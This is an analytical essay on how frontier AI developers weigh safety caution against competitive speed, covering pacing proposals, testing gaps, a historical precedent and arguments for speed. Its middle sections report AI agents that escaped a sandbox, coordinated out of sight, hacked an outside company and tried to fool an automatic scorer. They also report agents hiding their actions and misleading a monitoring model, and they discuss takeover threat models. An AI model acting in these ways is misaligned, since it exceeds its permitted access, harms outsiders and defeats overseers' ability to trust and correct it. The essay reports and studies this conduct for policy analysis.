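# Scientific caution and competitive speed in frontier AI development, and the role of precise capability definitions

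## The decisions in which caution and speed conflict

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model with abilities at or near the highest level reached so far. Developers of these models include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They compete with one another, and with developers in other countries, for customers, investors and researchers, largely by trying to build better models sooner. Many of the people who run these companies also say that making models safe takes more time than the competition allows. Caution and speed conflict when a developer has a model or a training run ready and must decide whether to go ahead.

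Most of these decisions concern capability, which means what a model can do with suitable tools, prompting and effort, whether or not it normally does so, just as a person who can swim has that capability while sitting at a desk.

### Where a developer can wait

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text and other data, while engineers watch its average error (the pretraining loss) fall. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts. Waiting at this stage means starting later, which delays every later step as well. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports one such delay, in which Anthropic moved the pretraining of that model from November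 to January. The benefit of waiting is that, in the meantime, there is no new model that someone could steal or that could misbehave.

Postponing pretraining holds a developer back less than one might expect, because it can keep improving the models it already has. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that since early 2025, capability gains have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computing power at the time of use. Anthropic also kept its smaller research projects running during the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

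Post-training turns the raw model into something people can use. Engineers use reinforcement learning, rewarding the outputs they want and penalising the ones they don't, to teach the model to reason, use tools and follow instructions. They alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. A developer can pause part of this work by switching off the training tasks it considers risky. Anthropic did that in 2026 while it hardened its sandboxes, the sealed-off computing environments in which models practise, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The model then misses whatever skills those tasks would have taught. A complete halt would also stop some safety work, because engineers train good behaviour at this stage.

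Next, and often before testing has finished, the company's own staff start using the model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) defines such internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that develops it. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) put the period of internal use at roughly six months for OpenAI's GPT-4 and at least six weeks for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) raises the possibility that some models may never leave the company. What staff do with the model probably matters more than how long they have it, because the current model helps to build the next one. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists "privileged tasks" that shape the developer's own research and infrastructure, including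 AI research, generating training data and evaluating other models.

Researchers call this loop, in which AI systems improve the design and training of their successors, recursive self-improvement. The loop is "full" when no human takes part. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying short snippets out of chatbots to letting coding agents write entire files. In June 2026 the company put Claude's share of newly merged code above 80% but added, as Scientific American reported, that "we are not there yet".

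Waiting at the internal stage means keeping a new model out of the research that will produce its successor. Anthropic has announced a 14-day wait of this kind, which exempts alignment, security and safety work, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post sharply critical of the company. Because researchers building the successor can't use the new model during the wait, the successor can arrive later, which in turn delays its use in developing the model after that.

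Testing overlaps with all of this. An evaluation is a test procedure that yields evidence about a model's capability or behaviour. Elicitation covers the prompting, tools, computing time and extra training that testers use to bring out what the model can do, since a test without them may understate its capability. The result may put the model above a capability threshold, a stated level of capability at which a developer or a law requires specified safeguards or a halt. Safeguards are measures against misuse, theft or harmful behaviour of a model.

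Testing a model for longer costs sales, and it teaches developers more only to the extent that the tests can find the problem. Delaney and colleagues note that outside testers had three weeks with OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release. Doubling that time may well not have doubled what they learned. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap", in which test results before release do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk afterwards, and adds that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

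The developer may then choose a limited release. Mythos Preview went to a small set of cybersecurity partners, and Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the Trump administration wanted to approve access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer. While access stays limited, the developer can watch its few users closely and cut them off, but it forgoes most of the revenue and much of what it could learn from ordinary use, and other people the model would have helped go without it.

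General release makes the model available to everyone. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can still withdraw it. If the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, nobody can recall them, so the last chance to wait is before publication. Holding back general release loses the developer customers and income but barely affects its own research, since its researchers already have the model. It may slow other developers more. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* includes the argument that Chinese developers learn from American releases and would have fewer new models to study.

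### Slowing, pausing, restricting and stopping

People who argue about "slowing down AI" often mean quite different things by it, and someone can sensibly favour one and reject another.

Slowing means continuing the work at a lower rate. Many in the industry now prefer the word "pacing", which means slowing capability gains to a rate that safety work can keep up with. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Luisa Rodriguez, in an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, gives the example of a limit on the computing power for any one model that rises only gradually. Such a limit applies even when no one has found a problem.

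In a pause until a condition is met, work stops completely and starts again when somebody shows that the condition holds. Rodriguez compares this to a building site where engineers have found a crack in the foundations and the builders add no more floors until they have fixed it. Nobody knows in advance how long such a pause will last, which appeals to safety researchers but causes problems for anyone with a product schedule. Anthropic used a small version internally in 2026, when it gave the teams it had moved to security work a set of exit criteria to meet. Its postponed pretraining run combines a date with a condition. Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?* makes clear that the company can wait longer if the security work disappoints.

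Restricting access to a model changes who can use it but not how fast development proceeds. According to ChinaTalk's article, holding models back longer before release does not pace development, because capabilities keep growing inside the company. Restriction could even widen the gap between the company's models and those available to the public. Delaney and colleagues expect developers to grow more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because a release would help competitors.

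Few in the industry defend stopping AI development for good. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He is talking about AI development as a whole, so his position is compatible with Anthropic having just postponed one of its own training runs. Connor Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, describes the reasoning he hears behind such views. If somebody will eventually invent the technology anyway, an indefinite pause isn't practical, and the most one can hope for is to slow development down.

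None of the four requires withdrawing existing products. Rodriguez points out that developers could stop building stronger models tomorrow and people could keep using today's chatbots.

### Two meanings of caution

People who ask for caution may want developers to understand a system before building a stronger one, which is roughly Amodei's position. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones, but makes sense now because there is so much to study in current models. This kind of caution involves specific work that can, in principle, be finished.

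Others mean that developers should refuse to proceed until someone has ruled out serious harm. The 2025 open letter on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) comes close to this. The letter, reprinted in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, calls for a prohibition "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, along with strong public support. These conditions are so demanding that the pause might never end. Amodei replies to any demand for certainty that risks never fall to precisely zero, though good choices can make them very small.

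A test of understanding and a test of harm can give different results. Researchers might understand a model thoroughly and therefore know that it can help a criminal break into a bank, so it would pass the first test and fail the second. They might also have a model that has never done anything alarming and not know why. That model would fail the test of understanding, and it would pass the test of harm if a clean record were enough to rule out harm, which it probably isn't.

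A developer that waits for evidence of safety holds its model back, but a government that waits for evidence of danger before making rules lets the developer continue. The *International AI Safety Report* calls the government's side of this the "evidence dilemma", because early rules may be useless or harmful, and late ones may leave people unprotected.

### The situation in December 2026

AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, and developers' own measurements have convinced many observers that full recursive self-improvement is close. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 20 November that some expect it as soon as next summer. Developers have slowed or paused parts of their work this year, each on its own terms. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of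 ad hoc decisions, but a speed limit that binds every developer is still only a proposal. According to the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI development.

That statement appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. The signatories note that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and see a real risk that capabilities will then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They write that society may need "the option to buy time", but that the tools for controlling the pace of development across the whole frontier do not exist. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop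 them. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, described the statement as a call to slow development, which goes further than the text. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, more accurately describes it as a request to prepare the means of slowing, which people could sign without thinking it was time to use them.

On the first day, 1,134 people signed a request to Washington for a way to slow AI, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the total later reached 1,386. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape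 the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Meta declined to comment to CNN.

The signatories agree on less than their number would lead a reader to expect. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, and signed because he prefers planning to panic. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would like developers to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government steps in. As evidence of competitive pressure, the statement is testimony from people who work under that pressure and are well placed to know about it. But they also have a reason to believe that no company can slow down alone, because it would explain why their own employer hasn't.

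### A six-week delay

Suppose a developer is about twelve weeks ahead of its nearest rival and ready to train a stronger model, but its safety researchers ask it to wait six weeks while they find out why the current model sometimes conceals its mistakes. Waiting would cut the lead to about six weeks unless the rival also waited. A twelve-week lead is plausible, since Mint's report describes leading American developers as often only a few months apart.

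Waiting postpones sales and whatever good the new model would do, even if the rival waits too. In return, the researchers might learn a great deal or nothing. Suppose the developer weighs these considerations and decides that the research is worth at most two weeks of its lead.

A developer's decision to wait can depend on whether it expects its rival to wait too. If the rival waits with probability *p*, the expected loss from waiting is 6 × (1 − *p*) weeks. A developer willing to lose up to two weeks should therefore wait only if *p* is above two-thirds. At even odds the expected loss is three weeks, so it goes ahead, even though it would prefer that both wait. A developer willing to lose up to seven weeks waits whatever the rival does. An outsider who sees a company go ahead can't tell from that alone whether it cares little about the research or merely distrusts its rival.

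The calculation also assumes that both companies advance at the same rate. Rodriguez argues that this assumption would fail once one company's AI could do all of its research, because the company that kept going might then do several months' work in one month. If the rival in the example moved at double speed, it would erase the lead in six weeks.

An agreement to wait needs a defined start and end. If two competing companies promise to wait "until the model is safe", each will decide for itself when that is, and neither can show that the other has broken the promise. They could instead agree that the wait begins when a model, with stated tools and a stated amount of computing time, completes half of a fixed set of break-in tasks on a test network, and ends when a named safeguard has withstood outside attackers for thirty days. These conditions can be measured, but the companies can still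 dispute whether the tasks are the right ones and whether a developer might avoid the wait by deliberately keeping its model's score just below half.

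## The argument for letting safety research set the pace

Safety researchers who ask their company for six more weeks are usually relying on a more general argument, that developers should make models stronger only as fast as researchers learn to understand and control them. Amodei's essay of September 2026 is the best-known statement of this argument. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," Amodei wrote, and he gave two reasons. The first was that recursive self-improvement was beginning and progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves) had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack.

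He asked for three things. First, each developer would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access so they could verify its promises. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where laws hinder such agreements. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that compliance can be verified.

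About two weeks later Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research laid much of the groundwork for modern AI, joined OpenAI's Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and others in a paper on what might happen if AI took over AI research. A summary published by the research organisation GovAI, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, describes a possible "intelligence explosion", in which years of AI progress take months or less. It expects great benefits for science and industry, but warns that people may have little or no oversight of the research. Its recommendations include a speed limit on capability growth.

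Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has argued for years that general AI should be built using the scientific method, with careful experiments, rather than by moving fast and breaking things. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Hassabis also expressed support for Amodei's proposal.

None of them sets the argument out step by step, but it seems to need four premises:

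1. Nobody can tell, well before training a new model, what it will be able to do.
2. Methods for checking and monitoring models improve more slowly than the models.
3. Some mistakes harm people outside the company, or nobody can undo them.
4. Developers would turn the time they gained into safety.

The argument for letting safety research set the pace depends on four premises. First, developers cannot foresee a model's abilities well enough to prepare for them before training. Second, testing does not keep up, so developers cannot rely on discovering those abilities afterwards. Third, mistakes can do serious harm or affect people outside the company, so trial and error is not enough. Fourth, extra time can improve safety, so waiting has some benefit.

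### The Hugging Face incident

Much of the recent evidence comes from one event in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful one kept for internal research, could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it relied on a sandbox to keep them off the internet. The models escaped the sandbox and broke into OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report, OpenAI calls these actions unintended and a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test problems.

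Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and downloaded four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July. They also used login details belonging to other companies. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products. The company noticed something suspicious on 19 July, told Hugging Face on 20 July and informed the public on 21 July.

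OpenAI then let in three outside investigators, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and one contractor from the safety organisation Redwood Research. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes how the agents, which OpenAI had intended to work in isolation, coordinated a hack over several days on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*, and Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους* reports that 688 took part in the attack. Many of these wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside the scope of the test, but with few exceptions they joined in anyway.

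Early accounts, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, said that the agents had broken in to steal the test solutions. METR's explanation is instead that OpenAI had accidentally given some agents unsolvable problems, and they looked for ways to make the automatic scoring system accept false solutions. The agents attacked Hugging Face as part of their research into how to fool the scorer, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). Some agents accepted failure on their own task so that the others could learn from it.

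This account warrants some care. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that the investigators spent six days on site. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms and restricted the investigators to the week of the attack, although the agents' misbehaviour went back two months. The number of agents is probably more reliable than the motive, which the investigators had to infer from what the agents wrote.

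### Foreseeing what a model will do

Engineers can forecast a large model's pretraining loss fairly well from smaller runs. It is much harder to predict which tasks the model will be able to do at that loss, and harder still to predict what it will do when it works with hundreds of copies of itself. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI had trained its research model to be more persistent than many others and to collaborate more with other agents. Both qualities are useful in a worker, and the training produced them, but the company doesn't seem to have expected the combination to lead to an organised break-in.

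Forecasters have also misjudged how fast AI research would go. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood contractor on the Hugging Face investigation, expected AI to speed it up by 15 to 30 per cent this year, and METR's staff expected no substantial acceleration, until METR studied Anthropic and estimated that AI had roughly doubled the pace of research there. Zvi wasn't surprised, and in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* he asks why so many others were, when the companies had been saying much the same for months. He has a point, since people had been told about some of what they call unpredictable and didn't believe it.

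The September paper estimates from historical data that, without obstacles, progress could become ten times faster in about a year and a half, according to Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026). A year's research would then take about five weeks. The paper also lists possible obstacles, including shortages of data and computing power, and models that still cheat and disobey. It describes its evidence as preliminary, mixed and in some cases indirect, according to Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos de que la IA acelere*. Given these caveats, the estimate is a reason to prepare for fast progress but hardly a reason to count on it.

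Developers find it hard to predict what they are about to build, but that alone doesn't show that they should slow down. A developer could train the model, test it in a sealed environment and only then decide what to do with it. OpenAI was following roughly that plan in July. Whether it is a good plan depends on how well the environment is sealed and whether the testers would notice a breach.

### Whether checking keeps up

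In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez explains that safety checks might fall behind because, as recursive self-improvement speeds up, each round leaves less time to verify that the new model is safe before it helps build the next. Suppose that a thorough check takes six weeks and that progress is ten times as fast as now. During those six weeks, other models would make more than a year's progress at today's rate. The check would have to become ten times faster, or developers would have to wait for it.

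The length of each round also affects whether growth can run away. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) finds that growth heading to infinity at a definite date is harder to get than recent economic models suggest. It requires the time for one trip round the loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. Suppose the first new generation takes three months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total time never exceeds six months, so on paper infinitely many generations would fit into half a year. But if every generation must also pass a one-month check before it can help build the next, there can be at most twelve generations a year, however capable they become.

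This is a rather good argument for a fixed waiting period, even if the check finds nothing. It has limits, though, because Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never runs away in this sense, and twelve large improvements in a year might be far more than anyone could handle. At present, training itself imposes a minimum wait, since the September paper puts the time to train a large model at three months or more.

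METR's investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the material for them because they judged that reading it all themselves would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. Hjalmar Wijk of METR told the Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and that the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it. The investigators noticed no lies from Sol but, according to Mother Jones, admitted that they might not have detected any. Greenblatt saw no strong reason to suspect sabotage this time but expects that to change with future models.

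The slow response to the incident, however, was bad management, which a slower pace might improve, but it doesn't show that the science of monitoring has fallen behind. An internal OpenAI team spotted in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet, and the company now concedes that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". According to its technical report, the guardrails it uses in its products would have recognised the July attack as unsafe. OpenAI connected neither that team nor those guardrails to the experiment.

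METR's other findings suggest that the problem goes beyond one company. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied their best internal models for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. The report documents 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, and some of the agents tried to hide what they had done. But the number of incidents is a weak guide to how fast checking improves, because it would also rise if investigators got better at finding them. I know of no agreed measure of progress in safety research comparable to the scores that developers publish for capability. Without one, the claim that safety is falling behind rests mostly on the judgement of safety researchers.

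OpenAI has long given a different answer to the problem of checking. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman argued that developers learn how to make AI safe by releasing gradually stronger systems and correcting what goes wrong, while society gets used to them. His argument has force if tests before release miss a good deal, because ordinary users try things that no tester has thought of. The guardrails in OpenAI's products, which would have caught the July attack, may well have come from this kind of learning.

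But the model that did most of the damage in July had no users. A developer can learn from release only about models it has already judged fit to release, and its strongest models stay inside the company for weeks or months before that. Altman's argument also supports taking small steps more than it supports moving fast. In the same essay, he says the most advanced developers may at some point need to agree to limit the growth of the computing power they use for new models, which is close to what Amodei now proposes.

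### Mistakes that fall on others

Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's experiment, so the incident is a clear case of a developer's mistake harming an outsider. It undermines the idea that a company that tests its models privately risks only its own property.

The incident did no irreversible harm, and Amodei grants that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he worries that within six to twelve months, a swarm with the same tendency to misbehave and much greater ability could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

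Both extrapolate, and both assume that behaviour won't improve much while ability grows. OpenAI had switched off safeguards and set impossible problems, so a critic could fairly call the conditions of this incident unusual. But developers will want to test stronger models with their safeguards off too, for the same good reason, so those conditions are likely to return with more capable agents.

The September paper goes further and warns that superintelligent systems could escape human control irreversibly. Paul Christiano, who researches alignment (making a model's aims and behaviour match what people intend), now sees "meaningful risk" of such a loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). His opinion carries some weight because he had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and safely.

 

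Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that events will move this quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners got little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories, and hospitals, banks and courts will likewise take years to rebuild their work around AI, especially where errors are dangerous. On this view society has time to notice mistakes and correct them, and it should focus on becoming more resilient instead of holding back the technology.

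They are probably right about hospitals. Their argument is weaker for harm that doesn't depend on adoption. Hugging Face, for example, didn't have to adopt OpenAI's research model to be harmed by it. AI companies are also unusually quick to use AI in their own research, so slow adoption elsewhere would protect the public more from badly designed products than from an accident inside a developer.

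Delay can do irreversible harm as well. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published by the research group Forethought, suggests that automated research could bring medical advances that drastically extend healthy life. If so, some people who would otherwise have lived will die during any pause.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom develops this objection in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers the interests of people who already exist, all of whom will eventually die without a great medical advance, and concludes that they should often accept even a high risk of catastrophe. But in many of his models, the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then pause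 briefly before full deployment.

A rough calculation shows that the disagreement depends on how much a delay would lower the chance of catastrophe. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75 per cent of everyone alive. Suppose, very generously, that powerful AI would prevent all these deaths from the day it arrived, and that a catastrophe would kill everybody. If we count only people now alive and treat every death as equally bad, a year's delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points. Somebody who puts that chance at 10 per cent should accept the delay if a year of safety work would remove a tenth of the risk, but not if it would remove only a twentieth.

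In reality AI would not save everyone at once, so a year's delay would lead to fewer deaths than if it did. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the number would be lower still, because doctors would spend the year learning to use the models they already have. The objection that AI will spread slowly therefore weakens the objection that every month of delay causes a great many deaths. Whichever objection one accepts, the case for waiting depends heavily on how much safer a year's delay would make AI.

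### Turning time into safety

Amodei thinks that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time for better alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), more thorough testing and what he calls operational excellence. Operational excellence roughly means doing carefully what one already knows how to do.

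The case is strongest for that last kind of work. After the July incident, OpenAI listed repairs that included tighter limits on network access, stronger isolation of experiments, better monitoring and a central process for responding to incidents. Engineers know how to do these things, and a company that gives them a few more months will very likely have safer systems.

It is much less clear what a few months would do for alignment, since nobody knows how much remains to be discovered. Zvi accepts in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but he doubts that good operations and moderate caution will be enough for much stronger ones. He reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano has called for a pause until alignment and security are much improved. If Zvi and Christiano are right, Amodei's year or two might run out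 before the research is finished.

AI could perhaps do much of the safety research. The automation that speeds up capabilities research would then speed up safety research too, and a short delay would allow far more safety work than it does now. METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol is mildly encouraging, because the model processed more material than three people could have read. But the agents it was studying easily misled it. Such an assistant is most useful where people can check its answers without much effort, which is hard to do in much of alignment research.

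Another objection is that a pause lets developers take one large jump when training resumes instead of several small ones, because chip factories keep working, data centres keep growing and researchers keep having ideas in the meantime. People in the field call the unused capacity an overhang, and Altman gave it in 2023 as a reason to prefer building AI sooner. If available computing power doubled every year, a two-year pause would let the next model use four times as much as the last, and researchers would never get to study a model in between.

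The problem grows with the length of the pause. At the same rate of growth, a six-week delay adds about 8 per cent, which is barely an overhang. A long pause could end with a limit that rises gradually, so that developers take the missed steps one at a time. That limit would have to hold when everyone is most impatient to start again, though, and a badly planned pause might not include one. The objection therefore applies much more to a years-long halt that is lifted all at once than to a steady pace.

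The timing of a slowdown also matters, and Amodei thought 2023 was too early. Tom Davidson of Forethought, quoted in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, says the time to go slowly is when the most extreme risks are emerging, which he expects to be the period of automated AI research. Bostrom's proposal for a late, brief pause rests on similar reasoning. But a developer has to recognise this period while it is happening, and competitors will be least willing to wait when their models are improving fastest.

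In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warn that slowing AI would put large benefits at risk and that the dangers remain uncertain. They therefore recommend steps that would give governments the means to slow automated research if they need to, and that would do little harm if the dangers turned out to be exaggerated. Someone could support these steps without being sure that a year's delay would be worthwhile.

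### Asilomar as a precedent

Biologists tried something like this in the 1970s. They had learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some worried about what they might create. Paul Berg of Stanford had planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a species of bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues objected.

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in which they asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins, and the other would have joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. Researchers appear to have observed the moratorium, though it had no legal force.

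In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the research should resume, under precautions that matched the estimated risk of each class of experiment. The lowest level of containment required little more than ordinary good laboratory practice, while the highest required sealed rooms with airlocks. For some experiments researchers also had to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, so somebody first had to breed them. The participants thought that a few experiments were too dangerous to do with the containment then available. The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976, and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

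The moratorium produced a set of rules and later a set of weakened bacteria, and it is the best evidence from history that scientists can use a pause to make research safer. But the biologists could classify an experiment from its plan, by looking at which organism's DNA they meant to put into which host. AI developers can't do the same for a training run, because they know how much computing power and data it will use but have to wait to find out what the model can do.

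The biologists also had much less money at stake. Nearly all of them worked at universities and public institutes, where a delay might mean losing credit for a discovery but not a large part of a company's revenue. Genentech, the first company to make a major business of the technique, was founded only in 1976. Most American researchers in the field depended on public grants, so the government could enforce its guidelines by threatening to withhold money.

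The number of actors is harder to compare. Many laboratories could afford the new DNA methods, while only a handful of companies can afford to train a frontier model, which ought to make a moratorium on AI easier to monitor. But the biologists belonged to a fairly small profession whose members knew one another and cared what their colleagues thought of them. Even so, Soviet scientists came to Asilomar while their government was starting a secret programme to use genetic engineering in biological weapons.

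Berg thought timing and money had mattered a great deal. In *Nature* in 2008, he advised scientists at publicly funded institutions to raise concerns about a new technology as early as possible, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated the field.

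## The commercial and geopolitical arguments for speed

Company scientists already dominate frontier AI research, and some of the pressure to move fast comes from the commercial money that worried Berg. But company leaders also give reasons for speed that someone concerned mainly with safety could accept. They argue that only a developer at the frontier can influence how the others behave, that whoever automates AI research first may stay ahead permanently, and that China will take the lead if American developers slow down.

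### Influence from the front

Amodei presents influence as the reason Anthropic exists. He argues that quite a few organisations can build powerful AI, so a cautious company wouldn't prevent it by staying out, but could put pressure on the others to be careful too if it took part and did well. He calls this a "Race to the Top". In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he explains that other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic has published them, that good practices attract talented staff, which gives competitors a reason to copy them, and that detailed public analyses of risk improve society's oversight of the industry. He adds that the phrase does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

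Amodei's best example is recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice there, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

The argument depends on competitors copying safety practices, and there is some evidence that they do. Anthropic promised in September to let evaluators work inside the company, and Altman soon said that OpenAI would do something similar, as Mathur (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*. But OpenAI had its own reasons to welcome outside evaluators after its recent Hugging Face incident. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called independent evaluators "industry best practice", but he said Meta was already using them in several areas, so his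 statement is weak evidence that Meta copied Anthropic.

Amodei concedes that the Race to the Top works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, though less powerfully, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Combining these two points, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, which induces other companies to join both races. He thinks this is a poor tradeoff because he considers Anthropic's "top" woefully inadequate, particularly when a company in second place could still push the others to improve.

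Mowshowitz is right that the case for leading is weaker than the case for taking part. Leading is worthwhile only if the extra influence reduces risk by more than the extra speed increases it, and nobody has measured either effect. He also worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic will praise whichever practice the company is proud of, which would mislead competitors about what attracts staff. That matters less, because competitors would still copy the practice.

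Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gives another reason to be at the frontier, one that doesn't depend on imitation. In Kantrowitz's interview *Sundar Pichai*, he says that a company there sees new capabilities earlier than others do. Safety researchers want that early view too. But evaluators with employee-like access could get much of it without building their own model, so this reason should weaken if more developers grant such access.

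Influence can also benefit the company that has it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei's proposed rules would let established developers write the regulations and shut out newcomers. An industry could copy the leader's practices because they are safe or because small competitors can't afford them, and outsiders might find it hard to tell which.

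### A lead that lasts

Many people in the industry believe that the first company to build a fully self-improving model will pull permanently ahead. If they are right, a small lead at that moment would matter more than a large lead today, and even a cautious company would have a strong reason to hurry if it trusted itself more than it trusted its competitors.

Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank who now teaches finance at the University of Chicago, doubts this. He argues in Mint that the leader might gain a month or two, but competitors could soon discover techniques that let them overtake it, especially if they can hire one another's staff. He thinks no winner is likely to dominate forever unless it disables or destroys its competitors.

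The record so far seems to support him. As he points out, the lead among AI models has changed hands regularly. This may make the race look closer than it is, because a new model can take first place by a very small margin, and a company that keeps its best model to itself for months can be ahead without appearing to be. But the models that people can use give no sign that any developer has a large and growing lead.

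The competition has stayed close even as AI has taken on more of the research. Google had fallen behind, but the four versions of Gemini 4 it released in the autumn of 2026 compete with the best models from other companies, according to Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, attributes the recent leap in its models to AI's help in developing them. Automation seems to have helped Google catch up, so its benefits may not be limited to the leader.

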